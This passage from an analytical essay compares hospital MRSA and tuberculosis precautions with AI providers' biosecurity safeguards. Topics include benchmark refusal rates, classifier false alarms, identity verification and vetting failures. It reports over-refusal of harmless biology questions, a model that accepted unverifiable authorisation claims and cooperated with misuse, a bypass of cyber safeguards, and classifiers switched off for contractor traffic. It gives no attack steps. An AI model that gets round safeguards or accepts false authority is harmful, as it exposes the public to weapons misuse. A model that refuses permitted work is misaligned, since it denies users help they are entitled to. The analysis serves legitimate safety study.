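| Contact precautions for known carriers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
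| Hazard ratio, MRSA in clinical cultures | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Hazard ratio, MRSA bloodstream infection | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| Hazard ratio, bloodstream infection of any kind | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Bloodstream infections per 1,000 patient-days, before and during | 4.2, 4.1 | 4.8, 3.7 | 6.1, 3.6 |

Universal decolonisation clearly reduced MRSA cultures and bloodstream infections of any kind more than screening and isolation did. Staff had to treat 99 patients to prevent one bloodstream infection. The side effects were a mild itch or rash in seven patients across the two decolonisation groups. Universal decolonisation also reduced bloodstream infections significantly more than targeted decolonisation did, but the difference in MRSA cultures was not significant. MRSA bloodstream infections were rare, so the differences in their rates could also be due to chance.

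So most of the infections that the universal approach prevented came from organisms that nobody was screening for. Kavanagh and colleagues object that ordinary skin bacteria account for the "vast majority" of the infections prevented. The trial's crude rates suggest a smaller share, a little over half, since infections with skin bacteria fell by 1.4 per 1,000 patient-days out of a total fall of 2.5. These infections can be dangerous in very sick patients, as Kavanagh and colleagues accept, and an MRSA swab would not have predicted them.

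Timing may have helped too. Universal treatment began on the first day, while carriers in the targeted group had to wait for their results. Those results came back the next day, much sooner than in Huskins's trial. Huang and colleagues also suggest that washing everyone left fewer bacteria in the unit for staff to spread.

Some of the universal group's improvement could be a return to normal after a bad year. Its hospitals started with the highest rate of bloodstream infections, partly because three of the four transplant hospitals were in it by chance, and ended at about the same rate as the targeted group. Huang and colleagues replied that they had compared each hospital with its own past, that infections with skin bacteria also fell in the group's non-transplant hospitals, and that MRSA cultures had not started unusually high. The last point is the strongest, but it applies only to the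 MRSA result. Kavanagh and colleagues also complained that the investigators added the "any pathogen" outcome to the public trial register more than six months after the trial ended. The investigators replied that they had settled all outcomes before the trial finished and before they analysed the data.

The hospitals assigned to screening and isolation had already screened and isolated patients before the trial, so a hazard ratio close to 1 was to be expected. Their ratio of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that isolation prevents only 8% of MRSA cases. The trial supports ending screening for MRSA in ICUs once every patient is decolonised. Because all three groups kept contact precautions for known carriers, it leaves open whether hospitals could then drop isolation as well.

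A European trial published by Derde and colleagues in 2014 comes closer to that question. As Kavanagh and colleagues describe it, MRSA spread less after ICUs improved hand hygiene and began daily chlorhexidine washing, but adding screening and isolation didn't reduce the spread further. This fits the loss model's prediction that isolation adds little where routine care is already good. It doesn't show what isolation would do where routine care is poor.

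Success with one universal measure is also weak evidence that another will work. Chlorhexidine reduces the bacteria on a patient's skin, so it still helps if a nurse forgets her gloves an hour later, whereas a gown doesn't remove the bacteria and has to work at every contact. Results also differ between antiseptics. *Central-line associated bloodstream infections in intensive care units* describes a trial in 72 ICUs in which antiseptic bathing did not reduce infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. A later before-and-after analysis of the same data found that infections fell from 1.48 to 0.90 per 1,000 line-days with chlorhexidine but did not fall with octenidine, another antiseptic.

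The cost figures favour decolonisation in ICUs, whether universal or targeted. *Universal vs Targeted Chlorhexidine Bathing and Nasal Decolonization in Hospitalized Patients* cites an analysis in which the universal approach saved US hospitals money. A surgical ICU described in *Impact of active screening for methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) and decolonization* spent about $8,200 a year on finding and decolonising carriers, while each MRSA infection cost about $23,300. These figures don't include the possible cost of resistance. Treating everyone exposes far more bacteria to chlorhexidine and mupirocin, and Huang and colleagues warn hospitals to watch for resistant strains.

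### Decolonisation outside intensive care

Huang's group then tried universal decolonisation on ordinary medical and surgical wards, in the ABATE Infection trial of 2019. The trial involved 53 hospitals in 14 states and about 340,000 patients during the intervention period alone. Overall, decolonisation did not significantly reduce bloodstream infections. The trial also missed its primary outcome, a reduction in clinical cultures positive for MRSA or VRE, according to a second commentary, *Viewpoint*, which argues for more control of resistant organisms at their source.

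Patients with medical devices appeared to benefit, with fewer resistant organisms in cultures and fewer bloodstream infections. This is plausible because a line or catheter gives skin bacteria a way in, and many ICU patients have one. But the investigators picked out the subgroup after seeing the data, so the finding supports running another trial more strongly than it supports adopting a rule. They also suggested that control hospitals had improved during the trial, since those hospitals could run their own campaigns on existing good practice.

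The same measure can therefore be worthwhile in one population and do little in another. Someone who read only the ICU trial might have concluded that every hospital patient should get an antiseptic wash.

### Does isolation harm patients?

*Patient Isolation Precautions*, a review, cites a 2003 study by Stelfox and colleagues in which isolated patients had 31 adverse events per 1,000 days, against 15 for comparable patients who were not isolated. The isolated patients also complained about their care more often. *Antibiotic stewardship and horizontal infection control are more effective than screening* summarises a French study that compared 170 isolated ICU patients with 980 others. The isolated patients had more preventable problems, such as errors in prescribing blood thinners and blood sugar that was too high or too low.

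Popovich and colleagues doubt that isolation caused the difference. Carriers tend to be sicker than other patients, and most studies of this kind did not adjust for how ill patients were. They give more weight to Harris's trial, because random assignment deals with that problem. In that trial, staff in the units with universal gowns entered rooms about 18% less often than staff in the control units (4.28 times an hour against 5.24). Adverse events were lower, at 58.7 per 1,000 patient-days against 74.4, though that difference could be chance. Staff were also more likely to clean their hands on leaving the room (78% against 63%).

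This is good evidence that gowns don't endanger ICU patients. It is weaker evidence about isolation as most patients experience it. Staff in Harris's intervention units used the same precautions with everyone, so no patient was singled out to be avoided. ICU staff also watch their patients closely, and a missed visit may matter more on an ordinary ward. The trial didn't test whether confining patients to a room makes them lonelier or more anxious. The drop in visits is the best-supported drawback of isolation, and the extra injuries Stelfox found remain uncertain.

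### Hospitals that stopped contact precautions

Some hospitals have decided that contact precautions for MRSA or VRE aren't worth the trouble. In October 2021, for example, Stanford's hospital stopped requiring gowns, gloves and single rooms for patients with VRE infections, as *Impact of stopping contact precautions on vanA plasmid transmission, Northern California, 2021–2023* describes. *A Risk-Based Isolation Strategy for MDR-Endemic Facilities with Limited Resources*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis by Marra and colleagues that found no significant rise in MRSA infections after hospitals stopped using contact precautions.

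Popovich and colleagues find this evidence thin. Most of the studies covered a single hospital, had too few infections to detect a moderate rise, and did not count patients who picked up MRSA without falling ill or who fell ill after going home. No trial had randomised hospitals to use or drop contact precautions for MRSA.

Supporters' case for keeping these precautions rests largely on results from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. In 2007 the VA began swabbing all patients and isolating MRSA carriers, alongside efforts to improve hand hygiene and staff awareness. By 2017, MRSA infections that began in hospital had fallen by 66%, while infections with the non-resistant form of the same bacterium had fallen by only 19%. Better hand washing should have reduced both about equally, so the gap suggests that the MRSA-specific measures helped. But MRSA bloodstream infections that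 began in hospital fell by 74% across the United States between 2005 and 2016, and most US hospitals never screened everyone, so the VA may have benefited from a national decline.

In 2020, during the pandemic, the VA let its hospitals suspend screening, precautions for carriers, precautions for infected patients, or all of these. In *Estimating Changes in Facility Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) Infection Rates*, Khader, Haroldsen and colleagues (2026) followed 121 of these hospitals over two years and 905,164 admissions. In the simplest analysis, hospitals that had stopped everything had about 48% more MRSA infections than those that had kept everything. When the researchers adjusted for how much MRSA each hospital had before the pandemic, the gap shrank to about 17% and was no longer significant. In the model that fitted the data best, it was about 13%.

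Khader and colleagues conclude that stopping the precautions was not consistently linked to more infections. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that stopping is safe. Given the standard error in their best model, the effect could be anything from about 11% fewer infections to 43% more. Staff were also wearing masks and other protection against COVID-19, which may have made up for the missing precautions.

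Other evidence from the same period is less favorable to stopping contact precautions. *Active surveillance and contact precautions for preventing MRSA healthcare-associated infections* (McCauley, Evans and colleagues, 2023) studied the same natural experiment. *Update on infection prevention in the ICU*, a 2025 review, reports that Evans and colleagues found more MRSA infections in high-risk ICUs that had dropped both screening and contact precautions. In England, MRSA bloodstream infections reached a 14-year high of 1,064 cases in 2024/25. Nobody has shown that relaxed precautions caused that increase, but it is a reason not to assume that MRSA will keep declining.

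Popovich and colleagues keep contact precautions as an essential practice, but accept that a hospital may relax them if it has no outbreak or rising infection rate, follows its routine precautions well and continues to monitor infections. They suggest that such a hospital might still use contact precautions for high-risk groups, including ICU patients and people with central lines.

A small 2026 pilot trial, *Targeted vs Standard Contact Precautions and Transmission of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, tested another compromise in one ICU. The unit enrolled 2,230 adults and alternated every two months between contact precautions for every patient with MRSA or VRE and contact precautions only for those likely to spread it, such as patients with open wounds or uncontrolled diarrhoea. The narrower rule kept an average of 0.56 more patients a day out of contact precautions, a modest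 difference for one unit. The trial was too small to settle whether infections would rise.

### Late signals, poor compliance and the routine layer

The parallels with AI are inferences, and the clearest is that signs of misuse may arrive late. A classifier can score a request before the model answers, but a provider may need weeks of requests to recognise a pattern of misuse, and by then the model has answered most of them. Faster detection would help, though the rapid MRSA test suggests that it may first benefit people who were never dangerous, by shortening their time under restriction.

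Compliance fails at different points in hospitals and at AI providers. A busy nurse might skip a gown, while a classifier runs automatically. But people still review flagged exchanges, decide whether to close an account and keep their login keys safe. A provider that measures only its classifier could overestimate its protection, as a hospital would if it counted positive swabs without checking who wore gowns. If a classifier catches two-thirds of misuse and reviewers act correctly on three-quarters of those flags, half the misuse gets through.

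The decolonisation trials support using an inexpensive routine precaution that reduces the hazard itself. Data filtering does this for an AI model, but it also removes some useful knowledge, whereas a patient loses nothing useful when chlorhexidine removes MRSA.

The ABATE result is a reason to test a routine safeguard in each setting where a provider plans to use it. A safeguard worth using in a specialised biology tool may achieve little in a general chatbot whose users mostly want help with email. REDUCE MRSA is no reason for providers to stop suspending accounts they have good grounds to suspect, since the most successful hospitals in the trial still isolated known carriers.

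## How well can providers tell dangerous requests and users from legitimate ones?

By one estimate, the swabs in Huskins's intensive-care trial missed about a third of the patients who carried MRSA. AI providers also depend on imperfect tests, whether they judge a request by its content or check who sent it. Researchers have measured how models respond to hundreds of prepared prompts, but the evidence on identity checks is thinner and comes mostly from incidents and first-hand accounts.

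### What BioTIER tests

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026) tests how AI models handle questions about biology. Most of the team work at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. The test has 542 prompts in three sets. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review.

| Set | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
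|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of topics with the highest risk, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic or widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

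For an ordinary user, models should therefore refuse 398 prompts and answer 144. The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from 10 developers, which produced 5,420 responses per model. Each prompt was a single message, and the models had no tools.

If the provider's system blocked the exchange, the response counted as a refusal. Otherwise three smaller AI models voted on whether the response contained the specific content requested. A real answer counted as an answer even if it was surrounded by warnings, while a vague reply about a related subject counted as a refusal. The three models agreed on about 96% of the responses they judged.

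Marshall and colleagues did not grade whether answers were correct or useful, so a low score may exaggerate how much a model would help an attacker. They also did not test jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, so a strict model's score may understate how much help a determined misuser could get from it. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark, though Marshall and colleagues report that funders had no part in its design or analysis.

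BioTIER also sorts requests by topic rather than by the sender's intent. A detailed question about engineering a virus counts as risky whether a vaccine developer or an attacker sends it. A model that refuses it gets credit, even though Marshall and colleagues think a verified researcher should get an answer. The scores therefore measure how well models recognise dangerous subjects, not their sensitivity and specificity in detecting people who intend harm.

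### Strict models and borderline questions

DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Only 10 of the 398 prompts were refused by every model in at least seven of its ten runs.

A low score can reflect a deliberate choice. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model than Sonnet, refused 41.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's policy of putting its strongest protections on its most capable models. That policy makes sense if a weaker model's answers are less useful to an attacker, but BioTIER doesn't measure how useful they are.

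Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on the risky prompts, answered only 76.3% of them. In an average run, it refused about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts and answered about 14 of the 398 prompts it should have refused.

An ordinary user would be refused much less often than that. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set are close to the boundary, including virology, biosafety and bioweapons, and the refusals by the two most restrictive Claude models were concentrated in those themes. Wybitul put questions about pathogens at about 0.85% of all queries. By a rough calculation, a model that wrongly refused 24% of those and nothing else would refuse about 1 query in 500. A microbiology teacher who asks many borderline questions would be refused at a rate much closer to the benchmark's.

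Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A strict provider may be able to loosen its rules most safely for conceptual questions, since an explanation of why a virus spreads easily usually helps an attacker less than a laboratory protocol does.

Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety. The four models with the highest refusal scores, all Claude models, made 42–45% of their wrong answers on that theme. A model with a 96% refusal rate overall may therefore refuse less often on the subject an attacker picks. The shared weakness also suggests that a second AI check may repeat the first one's mistakes.

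### Scores that change after release

Marshall and colleagues ran four of the models again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. Three had changed a lot within weeks. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports further changes in October and November.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
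|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Stayed near 97–99%, rising slightly |
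| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Stayed near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |

Some of these changes probably came from the safeguards around the models rather than the models themselves. In May, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model. By July, almost all of them came from a filter that blocked the exchange, so Google had probably added or tightened one. SecureBio also attributes the changes in Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 to how often such filters intervened.

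Opus 5.5 is the clearest evidence that a provider can reduce over-refusal without answering more dangerous questions. In one week, its refusals of BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts fell from about 90 to about 62, while its refusals of risky prompts barely changed. The earlier, stricter setting may still have had a safety benefit that BioTIER doesn't measure, because a broad filter can also stop jailbreaks and the benchmark contains none.

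Opus 5.5 still refuses far more harmless prompts than Grok 4.7. In early October, Grok 4.7 missed 11.5% of the risky prompts and wrongly refused about 3% of the harmless ones. Opus 5.5 missed about 1% of the risky prompts but, even after its improvement, refused 43% of the harmless ones. Grok's errors are clearly preferable for questions about school biology, but they may not be where a single answer could contribute to a pandemic.

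Providers, regulators and customers can't rely for long on a score from launch day. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* noted in June that a Fable 5 result obtained with the classifiers on may become outdated, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. GPT-5.5 became 15 points more permissive on risky prompts between two runs, so someone still relying on the May figure in July would have overestimated its safeguards.

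### False alarms in ordinary use

Benchmarks can't measure how often real customers run into a safeguard. Anthropic has published some figures for Fable 5, which hands flagged requests to a less capable Claude model, a step the company calls a fallback. At the launch in June, it put the share of sessions with a fallback at under 5%, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in tests across the company's products. Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes a further claim from September that users of the coding tool Claude Code could expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1.

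These figures include every flag, right or wrong, so they are not false-positive rates. But if dangerous requests are anywhere near as rare as 1 in 10,000, nearly every flag is a false alarm, and the June figure would mean a false alarm in up to one session in 20. The rate per request would be lower, because a session can contain many requests.

Anthropic also defines false positives more narrowly than many users would. The system card for Fable 5.1, which reports its safety tests, defines them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". In August the company still intended to block virology, toxicology and molecular design. Blocking a vaccine developer's honest question was therefore correct by Anthropic's definition, though it would be a false positive under the definition of specificity used for medical tests. The 85% cut helped students and patients asking about their lab results,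 but Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research.

Dangerous requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones partly because research on a treatment can share several steps with research on a poison. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

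Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless. An attacker with a minor jailbreak may then get answers only to these requests and not to the dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because narrowing that filter first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

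Tighter screening can inconvenience legitimate users, as an episode in June showed. After Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic introduced a classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed only ordinary defensive work that weaker models could also do, so the direct security benefit of blocking it was small. Anthropic also had another reason to act, because the report of the technique had prompted the US government to restrict the model.

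False alarms can also make a model worse at work unrelated to the hazard. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores suggests that the safeguards are responsible. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) highlights a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, where cyber safeguards lowered Fable's score on tasks with no cyber content.

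Security workers have described similar interruptions. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) recounts asking Claude Code in April to help find patterns in some new settings for git, a tool that tracks changes to code, and getting a policy warning instead. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports more than 30 public complaints from that month, including some about blocks on cybersecurity teaching material, structural biology and prompts in Russian. These complaints are weak evidence of the error rate, since nobody knows how many users had no trouble, but better evidence of the kinds of errors that occur. For example, a classifier that blocks harmless prompts because they are in Russian burdens people just for writing in their own language.

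The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the strictness in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that users who resent being sent to the weaker Opus model 5% of the time should compare this with the alternative of using Opus 100% of the time. That is a good argument for most users, who still get an answer, but a much weaker one for the virologist, whose professional questions nearly all go to Opus.

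Providers can reduce false alarms by checking flagged requests again before refusing them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first classifier can flag too much because its flags only lead to another check. The classifiers also read the model's reply along with the user's request, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers. But providers still can't tell from the conversation alone whether a user works for a vaccine company.

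### What an identity check establishes

A user can tell the model that he works for a legitimate organisation, and models may give such claims too much weight. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's tests, says that the relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 was that it accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify and cooperated with misuse. Identity checks verify users outside the chat, so access depends less on how the model judges their claims.

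Anthropic's verification programme can be compared with the "know your customer" rules for US banks. Banks have to confirm who a customer is, learn what that customer's normal activity looks like, and watch high-risk customers more closely. The comparison is useful because it separates a customer's identity from what the bank does with it. Checking a passport lets the bank connect today's transactions with last month's, keep a banned customer from returning under another name, and give the police someone to look for, but it doesn't show that the customer is honest.

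Suppose a graduate student applies to an AI provider for access to restricted biology capabilities. Her passport shows that she is a real person, her university email address shows that she has an account there, and her biosafety certificate shows that she has had training. None of this shows what she plans to do with the answers, whether her supervisor knows about the project, or whether someone else will be using her access next month. Marshall and colleagues list similar gaps: people share or fake credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise research, and intent is harder to verify than identity.

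The strongest evidence that a request is legitimate covers the task as well as the person. A penetration tester can show a client's written permission to attack a particular system, and the provider can check each request against it. The nearest equivalent in biology would be a safety committee's approval of a specific experiment. A virology degree is easier to verify, but it doesn't show that its holder has a legitimate reason to ask about a particular virus. Even with an approved project, an insider could do the approved work and unapproved work as well.

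In July, Marshall and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically deployed verification by institution for AI biosecurity. Anthropic has since begun to do so. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical research organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and there is a separate programme for cybersecurity. The life sciences programme is too new to show how well its checks identify dangerous applicants. This would also be hard to measure, because people usually reveal their intent only by acting on it.

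Providers therefore also monitor what users do after they have an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Such cases show that monitoring catches some people who got through the earlier checks, but not how many it missed.

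### When vetting fails

The largest documented failure involved people Anthropic was paying. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used Claude models through human-feedback platforms, where people chat with a model or rate its answers to help improve it. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and logging.

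Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. According to Anthropic, many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled group of attackers in its safety policy, people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. The Next Web's account doesn't establish that any contractor misused the access. But the group was so large that even if only one contractor in 10,000 had meant harm, that would have been five people.

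The vetting was weak, but the bigger mistake was to let the other safeguards depend on it. With the filters and logs off, nothing remained to stop or record a contractor whom a vendor had wrongly approved. In a hospital, by contrast, a nurse wears gloves to draw blood even when the patient has tested negative for HIV.

The git user reported a smaller failure. They applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, were approved within a few days, and found the vetting not "exactly robust". The model then helped them with a kind of work that the programme still prohibited. This is one person's experience of an early version, and in October Anthropic began requiring stronger evidence for its higher tiers. Still, it shows that the company had learned little about the applicant and that approval had loosened the safeguards further than the rules allowed.

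Providers can also verify a user and then fail to apply the result. SC Media relays complaints from April that Claude did not recognise customers' approved exemptions when they used it through the API.

Sometimes a provider has no usable check. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with immediate effect. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A hospital that had to keep an infection off a ward but had no test for it might similarly close the ward to all patients.

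### The dispute over verification

Supporters of verification start from the limits of content screening. OpenAI argues that restrictions have long hampered well-meaning security work, and that checks on identity and trust can reduce this friction. Marshall and colleagues take a similar position on biology and would open the dual-use set to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them.

The case for verifying users is persuasive for people such as virologists, who trigger content filters because of a profession they can prove. But verification doesn't resolve whether an ambiguous request is dangerous, although its supporters sometimes imply that it does. Instead of judging one question, the provider judges whether to trust a person with everything they may ask later. That judgement rests on better evidence, but a mistake lasts longer because it carries over to later requests.

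One objection is that verification and monitoring amount to surveillance. Forrester notes that Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and warns customers that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now closely linked. If logs linking a real name to questions about pathogens or software flaws leaked, they could embarrass or endanger an honest researcher. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to reduce this risk, an option for businesses that the company says protects data as well as not keeping it would, while still letting Anthropic act against malicious use. This option helps large customers more than it helps freelance researchers.

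Another objection is that identity checks exclude some legitimate users, such as a careful scientist in a country without a formal biosafety system. A provider that counts only its classifier's mistakes will miss these false positives.

Critics also object that private companies make these decisions. During the June suspension, The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that some of the roughly 200 organisations with an early preview of Mythos had kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been due to join but learned that it no longer could. Anthropic had not explained how it chose, and The Next Web concluded that a private vendor held power that belongs with a public authority.

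The example supports that conclusion only in part. According to the same article, the pattern followed the government's rule on foreign nationals. ENISA therefore probably lost its place because of a public decision, not a private one. Public authorities can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are. The objection is stronger against everyday decisions, in which Anthropic both writes the criteria and judges the evidence. Anthropic published some of those criteria in October, but applicants still have no one else to appeal to. An independent board like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data would answer this objection better than a more accurate identity check.

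## Should a restriction start before the danger is confirmed, and what should lift it?

A provider may test a model before release and still not know how dangerous it is, and someone may report a new way to bypass its safeguards after release. Vetting users doesn't resolve this uncertainty. Hospitals face similar uncertainty when a patient arrives with worrying symptoms and no diagnosis. They immediately start precautions based on the symptoms, called empiric precautions, and have rules for ending them.

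### Isolation while a test is pending

Empiric precautions work in four steps:

1. Staff check each patient for certain combinations of symptoms and circumstances, before or at admission.
2. They look up the combination in CDC's table, which lists the organisms to guard against and the precautions for them.
3. They start those precautions immediately and send samples to the laboratory.
4. When the results arrive, they end, narrow, change or continue the precautions.

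Doctors should suspect a disease more readily if it is common in their area. The examples below come from CDC's table, except the rule for when to end tuberculosis precautions, which comes from separate guidance.

| What staff see | What they guard against | Precautions added | What ends or narrows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | Meningococcus, a bacterium that spreads in droplets | Droplet | 24 hours of antibiotics |
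| Bronchiolitis or pneumonia in a young child | Several respiratory viruses | Contact and droplet | Droplet precautions can stop once tests rule out adenovirus and influenza |
| A draining wound that staff can't cover, with suspected invasive group A streptococcus | Streptococcus and *S. aureus*, including MRSA | Contact and droplet | Droplet precautions stop after 24 hours of suitable antibiotics |
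| Cough, fever and a shadow in the upper lung | Tuberculosis, respiratory viruses and other bacteria | Airborne and contact | For tuberculosis, another diagnosis or three negative smears |

Precautions can end because a test changes what doctors believe or because treatment makes the patient less infectious. The 24 hours start with the first antibiotics, so two days spent waiting for treatment don't count toward them. Precautions can also end one at a time, so staff treating the child may be able to stop wearing masks while they still need gowns and gloves.

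### The exit from tuberculosis isolation

CDC's rule lets hospitals end isolation for suspected tuberculosis only when doctors consider infectious tuberculosis unlikely and either another diagnosis explains the illness or three consecutive sputum smears are negative. For each smear, a technician examines a sample of coughed-up mucus under a microscope. Staff collect the samples 8 to 24 hours apart, so the third comes 16 to 48 hours after the first. At least one must be collected in the early morning because, as the Georgia Department of Public Health explains, secretions pool in the airways overnight.

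Doctors need several smears because one can easily miss the disease. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of infectious tuberculosis and each smear detects half of all cases. One negative smear lowers the chance to about 18%. If the smears' errors are independent, three negatives lower it to about 5%.

Some hospitals found this too strict. Commenters on CDC's 1994 guideline revision called requiring three negative smears excessive, especially for patients with only suspected tuberculosis (Federal Register, 1994). CDC replied that a patient could leave isolation once doctors had ruled tuberculosis out, but it kept the three-smear requirement for confirmed cases.

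The criteria for release are stricter where a mistake would be worse. Texas Department of State Health Services' *Guidance on Release from Hospital Tuberculosis Isolation* calls for three kinds of evidence when a patient's tuberculosis resists several of the main drugs. The patient needs three negative smears, at least two weeks of suitable treatment that they can tolerate, and at least two consecutive negative cultures (laboratory attempts to grow the bacteria).

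CDC's *Guidelines for Preventing the Transmission of Mycobacterium tuberculosis in Health-Care Settings, 2005* (Jensen, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) also advises that patients should generally not remain "suspect" for more than three months. The limit applies to the label and doesn't release anyone from isolation, but it pushes doctors to confirm or rule out tuberculosis. The guidelines attribute most of the remaining threat to health workers to patients whose tuberculosis nobody has suspected, which is a good reason to start isolation early.

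Written rules still leave room for judgement. Vanderbilt University Medical Center gives its doctors a flowchart that covers risk factors, such as HIV or a long cough with fever, and the smears already done, but it also asks them to weigh the risk to other patients and staff. *Guidelines for the Assessment of Tuberculosis Patient Infectiousness* (CDPH/CTCA, 2025), from California's health department and its tuberculosis controllers, describes a "moderate" level of restriction that lets people do many lower-risk activities outside the home with extra precautions. The evidence behind these rules is limited. No controlled trial in a country with little tuberculosis appears to have measured how much patients spread the disease in the first weeks of treatment.

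The Netherlands has the strictest form of isolation on suspicion. Under its "search and destroy" policy for MRSA, hospitals isolate high-risk patients on arrival and end the isolation if their swabs are negative. Patients can count as high-risk if they were recently treated in a foreign hospital or work with live pigs, even if they feel well. The policy is practical partly because MRSA is rare there, so few patients meet the criteria. A slow test becomes expensive when a unit isolates everyone, as the surgical ICU with the rapid MRSA test did.

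### Treating a model as if it were dangerous

Anthropic took a similar precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its policy allowed it to choose "a higher standard than we are sure is needed", as Anthropic put it in the announcement. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company had begun preparing the safeguards earlier, when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them.

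Anthropic's safeguards made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked help with a narrow set of weapons-related tasks. Because most customers would hardly have noticed them, Anthropic could justify them on weaker evidence than it would have needed to withhold the model. Preparing the safeguards early also mattered, just as a hospital has to build its isolation rooms before the patients who need them arrive.

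Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. The decision therefore depended on the company's own conclusion rather than a particular test result, and Anthropic could keep the protections even if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

A provisional label can also make it unclear which promises apply. The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of changing a commitment before releasing Opus 4. A commenter asked whether the company had technically kept the original commitment, because it had only treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and had not determined that it was one. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by tying its duties to the precaution, whether or not the danger is confirmed.

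OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on the web, as "High" risk in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the tool could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes the company as "treating" three models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels, its term for dangerous levels of ability. A model that reaches the threshold may not be dangerous yet, but the alert gives the company time to investigate and prepare.

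Anthropic has also tried a trigger that doesn't require it to confirm any danger. It promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. When it later judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, it relied on assessments it called "more subjective than we would like". Relative capability is easier to observe than danger, much as a nurse can measure a fever before anyone knows its cause.

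### What a negative trial can rule out

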